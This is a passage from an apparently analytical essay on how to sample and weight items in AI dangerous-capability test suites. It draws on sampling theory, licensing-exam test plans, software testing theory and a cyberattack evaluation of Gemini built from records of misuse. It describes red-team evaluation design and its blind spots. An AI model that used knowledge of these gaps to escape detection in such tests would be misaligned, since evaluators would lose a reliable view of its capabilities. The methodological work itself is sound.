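$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \text{ drawn from } q$$

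Owen shows that the best $q$ is proportional to $f$ times $p$. For misuse, this means that a threat should appear in the suite in proportion to its frequency times the harm the model would add per attempt. Neither frequency nor severity alone is therefore the right basis for a claim about total harm. We can't find the best $q$ exactly, because that would require already knowing the total harm we are trying to estimate. But $q$ must be above zero for every attack that could do harm, because otherwise the estimate would leave out some of that harm.

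Importance sampling can also go badly wrong. In one of Owen's examples, a software project has ten tasks of random length, and the aim is to estimate the small chance that the project takes more than 70 days. Stretching all ten tasks fourfold makes long delays common, but a single run out of 10,000 then carries 43% of the total weight, and all the runs together are only as informative as about five ordinary observations. The method worked well only after Owen identified the four tasks that determine the finishing date and stretched just those. The variance (the square of the standard error) was then about 1,200 times lower than with ordinary sampling.

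Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem with language models in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. They tried to pick informative questions for a large model by measuring a smaller model's uncertainty. When the small model was confident about a question but the large one wasn't, the question was unlikely to be selected but had a huge weight if it was. A few such questions dominated the estimate. On all four benchmarks, this weighting did no better than drawing questions at random.

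A partial remedy is a defensive mixture, in which the sampler draws a fixed share of the units, perhaps a tenth or a half, from the natural distribution $p$ and the rest from the specially designed one. If the share is a tenth, no weight can exceed ten. For a capability suite, this would mean drawing some items by frequency even if the main worry is catastrophe, in case the designers guessed wrong about where the harm lies.

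Researchers already use importance sampling to study rare behaviour in models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request, and matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They know the importance weights exactly because they can compute the probability of any answer under the model. A test maker who samples threats cannot compute the probabilities of attacks in this way.

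### Planned numbers for each class

Stratified sampling draws a separate random sample from each class, or stratum, of the population. The estimate for the whole is the sum of the estimates for the classes, and so is its squared standard error:

$$\hat H = \sum_k N_k\,\bar y_k, \qquad SE^2 = \sum_k \frac{N_k^2\,S_k^2}{n_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of attempts in class $k$, $n_k$ is the number of test items drawn from that class, $\bar y_k$ is the average harm over those items, and $S_k$ is the spread of harm within the class. The test maker fixes $n_k$ beforehand, so no class can be left out by chance.

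Neyman worked out how to divide a fixed number of items $n$ so that the standard error is as small as possible. In the form that Zuev (2013), in *Math 408, Lecture 19*, presents, with counts in place of shares, the rule is

$$n_k = n\,\frac{N_k S_k}{\sum_j N_j S_j}$$

A class should get more items if it is larger and if its members differ more. If every member of a class gave the same result, one item would be enough to measure it. This rule is known as Neyman allocation, although Tchuprow had already derived it in 1923.

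In the example, the spread of harm per attempt is 0.3 units for fraud, about 22 for intrusion and about 9,950 for mass-casualty attacks. Multiplying each spread by the number of attempts gives roughly 2,970, 2,160 and 9,950, so the best division of 100 items is about 20 for fraud, 14 for intrusion and 66 for mass-casualty attacks.

| Design (100 items) | Fraud | Intrusion | Mass-casualty | Standard error of the total |
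|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw by frequency | 99 | 1 | 0 | about 100,000 |
| Random draw by attempts × harm | 8 | 8 | 84 | about 1,700 |
| Equal numbers per class | 33 | 33 | 34 | about 1,800 |
| Neyman allocation | 20 | 14 | 66 | about 1,500 |
| Mass-casualty items only | 0 | 0 | 100 | no estimate of the total |

The optimal sample is far more precise than a draw by frequency, but its precision is still poor. A standard error of 1,500 on a total of 2,485 means the test could easily miss by more than half. The estimate also moves in large steps, because each success on a mass-casualty item adds 1,515. About half the time, the model fails all 66 of these items and the estimate lands near 1,485. To get the standard error down to 10% of the total, the team would need about 3,700 items, compared with some 16 million if it drew them by frequency.

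Real tests would do worse because some people usually succeed without the model. If fraudsters succeeded half the time without the model and 60% of the time with it, the rise would still be 0.10. But the test maker would have to try each item with and without the model, and if the two results were independent, the standard deviation of the difference would be 0.7 instead of 0.3.

In the example, equal numbers per class do nearly as well as the optimum, because most of the improvement comes from giving the rare, severe class enough items. This is useful because the optimum depends on the spreads, which nobody knows before running the test. Neyman warned that adjusting the numbers on a wrong guess can give a larger error than sampling each class in proportion to its size, and he recommended proportional samples when the researcher has no good information. *TS-Neyman* (2026) proposes estimating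 the spreads during the test and revising the allocation as results come in. That may help little with a class in which the model almost never succeeds, since the first few dozen items may all be failures and the class will look as if it had no spread.

Liu and colleagues estimated the spreads by asking a smaller model each question ten times and measuring how consistent its answers were. With 70 questions, their allocation cut the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with random selection. On average, it needed 22.9% fewer questions to reach a given precision. These savings are useful but tiny compared with the gain in the invented example, because every question in an academic benchmark counts equally, while one success in the example can do 100,000 times as much harm as another. The method also can't correct for anything missing from its pool of questions.

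### Why hand-picked items give no estimate

All these formulas require the probability that each item would enter the suite. An item that an expert picks because it seems important has no such probability, so it can't be weighted and the estimate has no valid standard error. Adding more expert-written items doesn't fix this. A presence claim doesn't need the weights, because one success establishes it, however the tester found the attack.

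Neyman's paper attacked the view, held by many statisticians in the 1920s, that careful hand-picking was as good as random selection. His main example was a sample from the 1921 Italian census. Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani wanted to keep a representative part of the records before the rest were destroyed. They picked 29 of Italy's 214 districts to match the national averages of seven characteristics, such as the birth rate. The sample matched those averages, but it often matched poorly on other characteristics. The match was worse still for how values were distributed around the averages, even for the seven characteristics Gini and Galvani had used.

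Neyman allowed that such a sample may sometimes give perfect results, but he attributed them to "the uncontrollable intuition of the investigator and good luck". He objected that the investigator can't tell a good sample from a bad one without surveying the whole population. For a study of Polish workers, he instead advised random draws within 113 strata. The survey took 1,621 small groups out of 123,383, little more than 1%. He could still calculate, with a 1% chance of being wrong, that calculations based on the results would be off by no more than 5%.

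An expert panel that balances a capability suite across known features, such as the type of weapon and the skill of the attacker, has the same problem as Gini and Galvani. The suite may represent the domain well on those features and badly on whatever makes the model succeed. Dividing the suite into classes doesn't solve this. The course notes *Stratified Sampling* use the term "stratified sampling" only for random draws within each class, and call nonrandom selection within classes "quota sampling". By that definition, a suite with 25 expert-written items in each of four classes is a quota sample. It includes every class, but the formula for the standard error doesn't apply to it.

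Few benchmarks meet the condition. Of those that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 7.0% relied exclusively on random sampling.

Experts could still write the items. If they wrote 1,000 and a computer drew 100 at random, the score would be a valid estimate for the pool of 1,000, with a known margin of error. Generalising from the pool to the threat domain would require judgement, but only about what the experts left out. Software testers go further when they can, and draw test cases from an operational profile, a record of how people use the program. No such record exists for attacks that nobody has attempted. Insisting on random sampling would then exclude the threats that worst-case suites are meant to cover, which is a good reason to keep hand-picked items for presence claims.

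Neyman also mentioned that deliberate selection works better than random selection when the aim is to learn how one quantity depends on another. A researcher who wants to know how a model's success falls as tasks get harder should choose tasks across a wide range of difficulty, because a random draw might include only tasks of medium difficulty.

### The number that no capability test measures

The calculations so far assumed that the number of attempts is known. That may be roughly fair for fraud, but it isn't for mass-casualty attacks, and the total depends heavily on how often people attempt them. If people attempt such an attack once in ten years instead of once a year, these attacks contribute 100 units, or 6% of the added harm. If people attempt one ten times a year, they contribute 10,000 units, or 87%. The total rises from 1,585 to 11,485 even though the model and its test results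 are the same.

The best design also depends on the attempt rate. Neyman allocation would give mass-casualty attacks about 16 of the 100 items if there were one attempt in ten years, and 95 if there were ten attempts a year. A test maker therefore has to assume an attempt rate before writing the suite. Equal numbers of items per class are again a reasonable hedge for someone who has no idea what the rate is.

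The standard errors above don't include this uncertainty, and adding test items wouldn't reduce it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that reliable risk estimates are lacking for the rare, high-impact events typical of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and suggests that this is why developers rely on human uplift studies for these threats. It also cites an estimate that malicious theft of pathogens could occur once in 50 to 200 years, which is a fourfold range for only one route to a weapon.

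Comparisons between models can also depend on the assumed rate of mass-casualty attempts. Take a second invented model that doubles the rise in fraud to 0.20, matches the first on intrusion and gives no help with mass-casualty attacks. Its added harm is 2,475, almost the same as the first model's 2,485. The second model is clearly more dangerous if there is one mass-casualty attempt in ten years, but the first is if there are ten a year, so two teams that agree on every test result could still rank the models in opposite orders because they assume different rates.

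The ranking of two models doesn't depend on the attempt rates only if one model is at least as helpful as the other in every class. Otherwise, a developer can publish the rise in success for each class and show the total for several attempt rates. Readers who disagree with those rates can then use their own.

### Heavy tails, averages and maxima

A quantity has a heavy tail if a few very large values can make up much of its total. Wealth has one, since a single billionaire can own more than everyone else in a room combined, but height doesn't, since the tallest person alive would barely change a crowd's average. For harm, it depends on whether attacks become rarer faster than they become more harmful. In the example, a successful intrusion does 100 times as much harm as a fraud and attempts are 100 times rarer, so the harm at stake is the same for both. A mass-casualty attack does 1,000 times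 as much harm as an intrusion and is 99 times rarer, so the harm at stake is about ten times greater.

The standard mathematical model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that harm exceeds a level $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = x^{-\alpha}, \qquad x \ge 1$$

The smaller $\alpha$ is, the heavier the tail. If $\alpha$ is 1, attacks that exceed ten times a given level of harm are ten times rarer than attacks that exceed that level. When $\alpha$ is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and the usual formula for the standard error no longer works. When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the average is also infinite, and the average of a sample tends to grow as the sample does. Real harm is limited by the number of people and the amount of property, so the true average is finite. But a sample with no attacks near that limit will behave as if harm were unlimited.

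Adding a fourth class to the invented example shows the effect. An attack attempted once in 1,000 years, with harm of 100 million units and a 0.01 rise in the probability of success, adds 1,000 units a year. That equals the whole mass-casualty class and would raise the total by 40%. No incident database would include such an attack, and the result would depend more on whether an expert panel thought of it than on which allocation rule was used.

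Past records usually make a heavy tail look lighter than it is. At one attempt a year and a 1% success rate, 30 years of records would contain no successful mass-casualty attack 74% of the time. An average computed from those records would leave out 1,000 units of harm a year. In the other 26% of cases, the records would contain at least one success, and the average would overestimate the harm.

Reweighting and Neyman allocation are designed to estimate a total or an average. *TS-Neyman* states that its objective is precision for an average performance metric. A presence claim instead depends on a maximum, the most harmful thing that the model can help someone do, and finding a maximum is a search problem. If the model can help with only one of 10,000 attack scenarios, a random draw of 100 has a 1% chance of including it. If an expert can narrow the list to the right 1,000, a random draw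 of 100 from those has a 10% chance. The expert can also follow hunches, drop unpromising lines and retry a near miss until it works, which are good practice in a search but would ruin an estimate of the average.

The success rate of such a search reflects the red teamers' skill at choosing attempts as well as the model's capability. The worst result they find is only a lower limit on the worst that exists. In one of Owen's examples, an automated method searches for rare events that can arise in two equally likely ways. It finds only one of them, so it underestimates the probability by about half. Owen recommends assigning part of the sample to each known way a system can fail, as he and his colleagues did for roughly 5,000 failures of an electrical grid. He cautions that this covers only the failures "that we know of".

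Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, can be used to extrapolate beyond the worst result in a sample. Angell and colleagues used it to predict worst-case harm on requests they had not tested. The extrapolation needs a sample of ordinary draws, and its accuracy depends on how closely the new requests resemble the tested ones. A collection of experts' worst cases is poorly suited to this method because it leaves out the ordinary cases that could be used to estimate the shape of the tail.

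A team with a fixed budget can still pursue both aims if it keeps their results separate. It might use half its items for a search and draw the other half at random within classes. A success in the search would be enough to claim that the capability is present, but the team would use only the random draws to estimate added harm.

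## How professional exams and software tests weigh common against critical cases

Boards that license doctors and nurses have had to weigh common cases against critical ones for decades, because an exam can cover only a small part of a job. A family doctor sees many more sore throats than cases of meningitis, but missing meningitis can kill the patient. Software testers similarly choose between testing everyday uses of a program and looking for the rare input that makes it fail. People in both fields have had to set actual weights, and researchers have worked out how much difference the weights make.

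### From a survey of the job to a test plan

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items represent all the important parts of what the test measures. For a licensing exam, those parts are the knowledge and skills someone needs to practise safely. *Assessment for Licensing and Certification* (Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl, 2025), a chapter in the fifth edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement*, describes protecting the public as the most important purpose of a licence. Skills that only help people advance their careers therefore don't belong in the exam.

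Boards find out what a job involves through a systematic study called a practice analysis. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, treat it as the usual basis for a licensing exam. Margolis and colleagues suggest repeating it about every seven to ten years, with extra reviews after sudden changes. For instance, when the guidelines on hormone replacement therapy changed in the early 2000s, the makers of the US medical licensing exam reviewed the related questions.

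Knapp and Knapp's *Practice Analysis* (1995) describes the procedure. A consultant reads job descriptions and training materials, interviews five to ten practitioners and drafts a list of tasks, which a committee of 12 to 15 experts corrects. After a trial run, the board sends the list to a representative sample of the profession. The recipients rate each task, often for how frequently they do it and how critical it is to protecting the public. Committees then drop the inessential tasks and decide what share of the exam each remaining area should get, which produces a test plan for the question writers to follow. NCSBN's *The Life Cycle of the NCLEX Test Plan* describes how the organisation behind the American nursing exams surveys thousands of newly licensed nurses and reviews its plans every three years.

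The ratings guide the plan but don't fully determine it. Knapp and Knapp cite Michael Kane, a specialist in the validity of licensing exams, who advises boards to give criticality the most weight and not to weight frequency heavily, because an incompetent practitioner can do grave harm. They also want committees to allow for problems that are "uncommon, but harmful if missed", since the survey results may underweight them.

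Boards don't just let experts write the plan from memory, though. According to Knapp and Knapp, even a large and diverse committee tends to fall back on its members' beliefs if nobody impartial does the groundwork first. Measurement Research Associates, a testing consultancy, says that practitioners may be the best judges of frequency, but that the quality of the experts' judgement may affect the plan more than the study's method does. Surveys also have a weakness, because usually only 25% to 35% of recipients reply.

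A court can reject a professional exam that isn't based on a documented analysis of the job. Margolis and colleagues recount a New York case, *Gulino*, in which African American and Hispanic teaching candidates challenged a certification test. The test's developer had consulted education experts and surveyed teachers, but the court found that the developer had not started from an analysis of teachers' tasks, documented whom it interviewed or linked the questions to what competent teaching requires. A suite of worst-case tests based only on an expert workshop would have trouble meeting that standard.

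### Seven weightings of one exam

In *Validating the Test Plan Specifications*, O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues (2019) calculated how the American Board of Family Medicine's certification exam would change if the board gave frequency and criticality different weights. They used a 2012 national survey of doctor visits to estimate how often family doctors nationwide encounter each diagnosis. To measure criticality, a panel of experts rated how critical it is to diagnose and treat each condition correctly, using a four-point scale. A statistical model corrected for raters who were generally stricter or more lenient than the others.

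The panel also sorted the diagnoses into the exam's 16 content categories. O'Neill and colleagues rescaled the frequencies and the criticality ratings so that each set summed to 1 across all diagnoses. They then combined the two sets in seven proportions, from frequency alone to criticality alone, and compared the resulting category shares with the exam's existing plan.

| Weighting | Correlation with existing plan | Cardiovascular | Neurologic | Musculoskeletal |
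|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency only | 0.90 | 17.6% | 4.5% | 14.6% |
| 3 × frequency + criticality | 0.87 | 15.3% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| 2 × frequency + criticality | 0.85 | 14.6% | 6.0% | 14.9% |
| Frequency + criticality | 0.80 | 13.0% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Frequency + 2 × criticality | 0.72 | 11.5% | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| Frequency + 3 × criticality | 0.68 | 10.8% | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| Criticality only | 0.50 | 8.5% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
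| Existing plan | | 12% | 3% | 12% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the shares in the two plans rise and fall exactly in step. A plan based on frequency alone came closest to the existing plan, with a correlation of 0.90. The board had based the existing plan on an earlier round of the same national survey, so the close match mainly shows that family doctors were still seeing similar patients. It doesn't show that frequency is the right basis for an exam.

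The choice of weights affects some categories much more than others. Weighting by criticality instead of frequency cuts the cardiovascular share from 17.6% to 8.5% and doubles the neurologic share, while musculoskeletal problems stay at about 15% throughout.

When only criticality counts, a category's share is the sum of the ratings for all its diagnoses, so a category with many diagnoses can get a large share even if few of them are serious. This may be why musculoskeletal problems get the largest share under that weighting. For the same reason, the cardiovascular result doesn't show that the experts saw little danger in heart disease. A worst-case test suite runs the same risk if its panel lists 30 variants of one attack with a virus but only one entry for sabotage of the power grid.

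Population-based care, which includes bioterrorism along with subjects like epidemiology and health policy, would get 0.7% of the exam under each of the seven weightings, but the board gives it 5%. The board chose that figure without considering frequency, because the category is hard to match to records of patients' visits.

O'Neill and colleagues supported keeping the plan, perhaps with small adjustments towards criticality. They concluded that the shares are "a policy decision that will not have an empirical answer", because the right weights depend on what the board wants the exam to measure. Data can only help check whether the board's decision is reasonable. Similarly, someone has to decide whether a capability suite should support a presence claim, a total-harm claim or something else, and incident data can't settle that. But once the test maker has chosen a total-harm claim, the definition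 of expected harm determines how frequency and severity combine, so the weights are no longer a free choice.

### Adding or multiplying

O'Neill and colleagues added frequency and criticality, but some boards multiply them. The American Board of Pediatrics, for example, traditionally calculated a task's importance as its criticality times its frequency, according to Brucia, Foley and Dwyer (2023) in *Advancements in Job Analysis*. They also give an example of an additive formula, which counts criticality twice and frequency once. In 1989, Kane and three colleagues published a method for combining the two ratings in licensing exams, and other testing specialists call his approach the multiplicative model.

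Expected harm is a product of frequency and severity, as in the formula for added harm, so doubling either one doubles it. Doubling only one doesn't double their sum, even if both scales are first converted to shares, as O'Neill and colleagues did.

The table uses the invented threats from the discussion of sampling theory to show how much the two methods can differ. It divides 100 items among three classes, first by adding each class's shares of frequency and severity with equal weights, then by multiplying attempts by harm.

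| Class of threat | Attempts a year | Harm per success | Items by adding | Items by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 9,900 | 1 | 49.5 | 8 |
| Intrusion into networks | 99 | 100 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Mass-casualty attack | 1 | 100,000 | 50 | 84 |

Adding frequency and severity gives many items to a class of threat that ranks first on either scale. Fraud is by far the most common class and mass-casualty attacks are by far the most severe, so together they get nearly all the items. Intrusion is in the middle on both scales and gets half an item, even though as much harm is at stake as with fraud. A test maker might well add the two as a compromise, but the suite would then have almost nothing on threats that are fairly common and fairly severe.

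Multiplying frequency by severity gives no test items to a kind of attack with no recorded attempts, however severe it would be. Adding the two would still give it a share of the items for its severity, which is an advantage when the records are poor. But it is better to replace the zero frequency with an estimate, such as one attempt in 50 years, and then multiply.

Multiplying ratings also gives a different result from multiplying the quantities behind them. Suppose frequency and severity are each rated from 1 to 5, with each step standing for a tenfold increase. A common nuisance rated 5 for frequency and 1 for severity, a threat rated 3 and 3, and a rare disaster rated 1 and 5 then all carry the same expected harm. Multiplying the ratings gives 5, 9 and 5, so the middle threat would get almost twice as many test items as either of the others. Adding them gives 6 each time, which correctly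 ranks the threats as equal, because the ratings are on a logarithmic scale and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. But the sums can't serve as weights either, since a threat rated 3 and 4 scores 7 but carries ten times the expected harm of a threat that scores 6. It is safest to convert the ratings into rough estimates of attempts and harm before combining them.

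The choice of formula matters less for medical exams than for tests of dangerous capabilities. The criticality scale in the family medicine study has only four steps, and the category shares based on frequency and on criticality had a correlation of 0.65, so weighting by either one alone still produces similar exams. Harm from misuse can range from a few dollars to many thousands of deaths, and the most severe attacks are usually the rarest, so the formula can determine almost the entire content of the test suite.

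### When one mistake decides the result

In most exams, a candidate can make up for a wrong answer with a right answer to another question. Specialists call this compensatory scoring. It works badly if some mistakes are much worse than others. For example, if an exam has 100 questions and a pass mark of 75, a candidate who answers 95 correctly passes comfortably even if they prescribe a lethal dose in one of the other five.

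Critical-error scoring prevents this. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (2017) describes its use in the US medical licensing exam, where scenario-based items tested clinical judgement. The examiners gave dangerous errors extra weight and deducted points for them. If the invented exam deducted 30 points for the lethal dose, the candidate's score would fall to 65, a clear fail. Critical errors also feature in exams for air traffic controllers and pilots.

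In a capability suite, the dangerous result is a success, so a critical-item rule would raise an alarm if the model gave real help with even one severe threat, however badly it did on everything else. OpenAI's thresholds work this way because a model reaches one by having any of the listed capabilities. The rule suits a claim that a capability is present, and it prevents an average over hundreds of harmless failures from hiding a dangerous success.

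Setting off an alarm whenever a model passes a single critical item raises the risk of false alarms. If a suite has 40 critical items and the grader wrongly marks 2% of failures as successes, a harmless model will set off the alarm about 55% of the time. To catch these errors, evaluators can repeat any critical item on which the model seems to succeed and have a specialist check the answer. This takes little work because there should be few such items.

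Critical-error scoring also does not test for threats that no item covers. An exam should not consist only of critical items, because competent practice involves much more than avoiding disasters and such an exam would leave out most of a doctor's ordinary work.

### Testing by expected use or hunting for faults

Software engineers have expressed the choice between common and unusual cases mathematically. An operational profile, which the engineer John Musa set out in a 1993 article, gives the probability of each kind of input a program will receive in use. For a cash machine, it might be 80% withdrawals, 19% balance checks and 1% everything else. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random from this profile. In debug testing, the tester looks for inputs that seem likely to cause a failure, such as a withdrawal made just as the connection drops.

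Most companies preferred debug testing in the 1990s, but some developers used a method called Cleanroom, which generally involved no debug testing. This disturbed experienced engineers who wrote software for systems such as flight controls. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, tried to settle the matter by calculating which approach leaves a program more reliable after testers have fixed every failure they found.

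In their model, a program has several faults. (Strictly, each is a "failure region", a set of inputs that a single repair puts right.) Fault $i$ has a failure rate $q_i$, the probability that an input from ordinary use triggers it, and a detection rate $d_i$, the probability that a debug test triggers it. A fault survives $T$ debug tests with probability $(1-d_i)^T$, and if it survives, it goes on causing failures at its old rate. The expected probability of failure after testing is therefore

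$$E_{\text{debug}} = \sum_i q_i\,(1-d_i)^T, \qquad E_{\text{operational}} = \sum_i q_i\,(1-q_i)^T$$

With a single fault, debug testing gives the more reliable program exactly when $d$ is greater than $q$, meaning that tests based on the tester's hunches find the fault more often than ordinary use would. With several faults, debug testing is sure to be better if its detection rate is higher for every fault, but that condition is hard to meet.

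Debug testing can look productive and achieve very little if it raises the chance of finding only some faults. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare" in which testers repeatedly find and repair faults that users would rarely have met, while the fault that causes most of the failures remains.

Even with very good hunches about where the faults are, debug testing may do worse than operational testing, which samples ordinary use. In one of the paper's examples, a program has one large fault with a failure rate of 1% and five small ones with rates of 0.1% each, so it fails 1.5% of the time. The aim is to reduce this to 1% or less with six tests, which requires finding either the large fault or all five small ones. Operational testing succeeds 5.8% of the time. The debug tester runs one test for each fault and has a 1% chance of finding the large one. If each of the other tests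 is certain to find its small fault, debug testing always succeeds. If each has a 70% chance, the success rate drops to 17.6%. At 50% it is only 4.1%, lower than for operational testing, even though each of those tests is 500 times as likely to find its small fault as a test drawn from ordinary use.

Which method works better also depends on the number of tests. In another example, a program has one fault with a failure rate of 0.1% and 19 with rates of 0.01% each. The debug tester is good at finding the large fault and poor at finding the rest. After 400 tests, the remaining probability of failure is 0.226% with debug testing and 0.250% with operational testing. The two methods are equal after about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, operational testing has reduced the probability to 0.07%, and debug testing only to 0.19%.

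Frankl and colleagues also worked out the best way to divide a fixed total of detection probability among the faults. A tester who can run only one test should put all of it on the fault that causes the most failures. With more tests, the tester should spread some of it to faults that cause fewer failures, and as the number of tests grows without limit, the best detection probabilities become equal. The best division never gives a fault a higher detection probability than another fault that causes more failures.

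These results ignore severity and weight each fault only by how often it causes a failure. If a failure from fault $i$ does harm $h_i$, the $q_i$ in front of each bracket becomes $q_i h_i$, and by the same reasoning, testers should look first for the fault with the greatest expected harm. For capability tests, the equivalent of a repair is a safeguard that blocks one route to misuse. A team that can run only a few tests before adding safeguards should therefore concentrate on the threats with the greatest expected harm, while a team that can run many should spread them across more threats.

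Operational testing is close to useless for faults that are extremely rare in use, because random inputs almost never reach them. Only debug testing can then improve the program further, and only if the testers' hunches about where to look are right. But debug testing can't show how reliable the program has become. That takes operational testing, and showing very high reliability would require an impossible number of tests. Worst-case suites can likewise help developers fix failures on catastrophic threats, but they can't show how reliable the system is against those threats in use.

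The theorems make simplifying assumptions, including that testers notice every failure and every repair works perfectly. Frankl and colleagues stress that their results are sensitive to such details and that no single method is best for every project.

### Where AI benchmarks get their questions

Developers of AI benchmarks seldom do the groundwork that a licensing board does. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used random or stratified sampling, while 27.0% used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever items were readily available. The 27.0% figure may be too low, because elsewhere the review uses it only for benchmarks that chose part of their items this way. Adding those that relied on convenience sampling entirely would bring the total to 39.3%. The shares may differ for dangerous capability suites.

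Convenience sampling was common partly because many benchmarks reused existing items. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks took items from earlier benchmarks and 38.2% took them from human exams or other existing sources. They illustrate the danger with a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on them won't predict how well it performs with large numbers.

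A benchmark that reuses exam questions also inherits the exam's weighting of topics. If a benchmark maker used the family medicine exam to test medical knowledge, about 12% of the items would concern the heart and blood vessels. That share reflects why Americans see doctors, which has very little to do with what a poisoner would want to know. A test maker who reuses a biology or network security exam should check whom it was written for and what its writers considered important.

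### Attackers choose their tasks

A licensing exam certifies that someone is competent in a known job. The exam board can survey practitioners about their work because they are easy to find and have little reason to hide what they do. Designers of dangerous capability tests can't survey attackers in the same way, and for the rarest attacks there may be nobody to ask.

Patients also don't choose their illnesses to match the gaps in their doctor's knowledge. If a doctor sees 1,000 conditions equally often and can't treat one of them, about one visit in 1,000 goes wrong. Attackers, however, can choose whatever works, so if a model can help with only one attack in 1,000, people who learn which one can use the model for that attack every time. An average score is therefore a sensible summary of the doctor's ability, but it may hide the only result that matters for the model.

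Frankl and colleagues treat the operational profile as fixed, which is reasonable when users have no interest in making the program fail. But an attacker who knows the right input can trigger a fault every time, even if ordinary users trigger it only once in a million uses, so the fault's failure rate in past use is a poor measure of the danger.

Many attackers repeat a routine that already makes money. Some lack the skill to switch methods, and others care about one particular target. Past frequencies are therefore still somewhat useful for predicting what attackers will do, probably more for mass-market fraud than for attacks by well-funded groups.

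Estimates of how often each threat occurs can go out of date much faster than a profession changes. A medical exam board can usually wait several years between practice analyses, which survey the work that practitioners do, and its exam has little influence on which diseases people get. A new AI model can change how often threats occur, because an attack that becomes cheaper or easier will attract more people. For a test maker, the closest available equivalent to a practice analysis is the set of tasks that attackers have already tried with earlier models.

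## Test suites drawn from observed misuse of AI

Google DeepMind built a set of cybersecurity tests from a record of this kind. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to develop 50 challenges for a model to solve. They wanted to help defenders decide where to spend their effort. Just as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical purchases, they proposed that evaluators track how much cheaper each new AI model makes a basket of typical attacks.

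### From 12,000 attempts to 50 challenges

The attempts came from the files of Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which investigates hackers, and involved users in more than 20 countries. Many are mundane, such as a question about a published software flaw or a request for help with a script. The figure therefore counts uses of AI, and a single attack could account for many of them. The team added investigations of real break-ins by Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, and a CSIS database of major cyber incidents to see how whole attacks unfold.

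From these sources, Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a website with traffic), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting messages between two parties), SQL injection (slipping commands into a website's database), cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page) and zero-day attacks (using a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about). They considered how often each attack turns up in real incidents, how much damage it could do and how much AI might help with it, but they give no formula for combining these criteria. They describe SQL injection as highly prevalent and associate zero-day attacks with advanced attackers and severe consequences, so a list based on frequency alone might have left zero-days out.

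The team then looked for the bottlenecks in each attack. They divided attacks into seven phases, from scouting the target to stealing data or causing damage, and used Mandiant's files to identify the hard ones. As a check, they surveyed ten of Google's offensive security experts, who attack systems to test them. The survey used 13 historical attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry, chosen because they had caused or could have caused catastrophic loss of life, major economic damage or state-level espionage. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google security expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. A phase that took at least 10% of the total counted as a bottleneck.

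Weaponization, or preparing the malicious tools, was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. Exploitation, or breaking in through a flaw, was a bottleneck in only four and took about 10%. With so few attacks, one case can dominate an average. Including the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 raises the mean cost of the final phase from $16,500 to $525,000.

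Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 challenges for their tests from a private library owned by the testing company Pattern Labs. The model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training, because the challenges aren't public, but the team could choose only from what was in the library. The benchmark also includes weights for individual techniques, based on how common each is in real attacks.

| Step | What guided the choice |
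|---|---|
| Seven attack types | Prevalence, severity and likely benefit from AI |
| Bottlenecks | Records of break-ins, and expert estimates for 13 severe attacks |
| Technique weights | Prevalence |
| 50 challenges | Fit to the bottlenecks and a range of difficulty, within one company's library |

Frequency matters at several of these steps, but so do severity and expert judgement, so the result is not a pure frequency-based suite.

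### Four success rates and one headline

Rodriguez and colleagues ran the challenges on an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 of the 50: both of the simplest ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate by skill was 40% in operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30% in malware development, 11.11% in reconnaissance and 6.25% in exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers judged that the model couldn't give attackers any breakthrough capability, and that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them work on a larger scale.

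If each challenge belongs to exactly one cluster, only one set of cluster sizes fits these figures: 15 challenges on operational security, 10 on malware, 9 on reconnaissance and 16 on exploitation. The headline result of 11 out of 50 (22%) therefore weights operational security at 30%, malware at 20%, reconnaissance at 18% and exploitation at 32%. These weights depend on how many challenges of each kind the team took from the library, and may not match how common the skills are in real attacks.

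Other weights would give a different headline for the same performance. Suppose a test maker decides that one cluster matters most and gives it 70% of the weight, with 10% for each of the others. If operational security gets the 70%, the score is

$$0.7 \times 40 + 0.1 \times (30 + 11.11 + 6.25) = 32.7\%$$

| Cluster with 70% of the weight | Headline score |
|---|---|
| Operational security | 32.7% |
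| Malware development | 26.7% |
| Reconnaissance | 15.4% |
| Exploitation | 12.5% |
| None (25% for each cluster) | 21.8% |

These weights are illustrative, but if a company had set a warning level of 25%, the model would reach it under the first two weightings and stay well below it under the next two.

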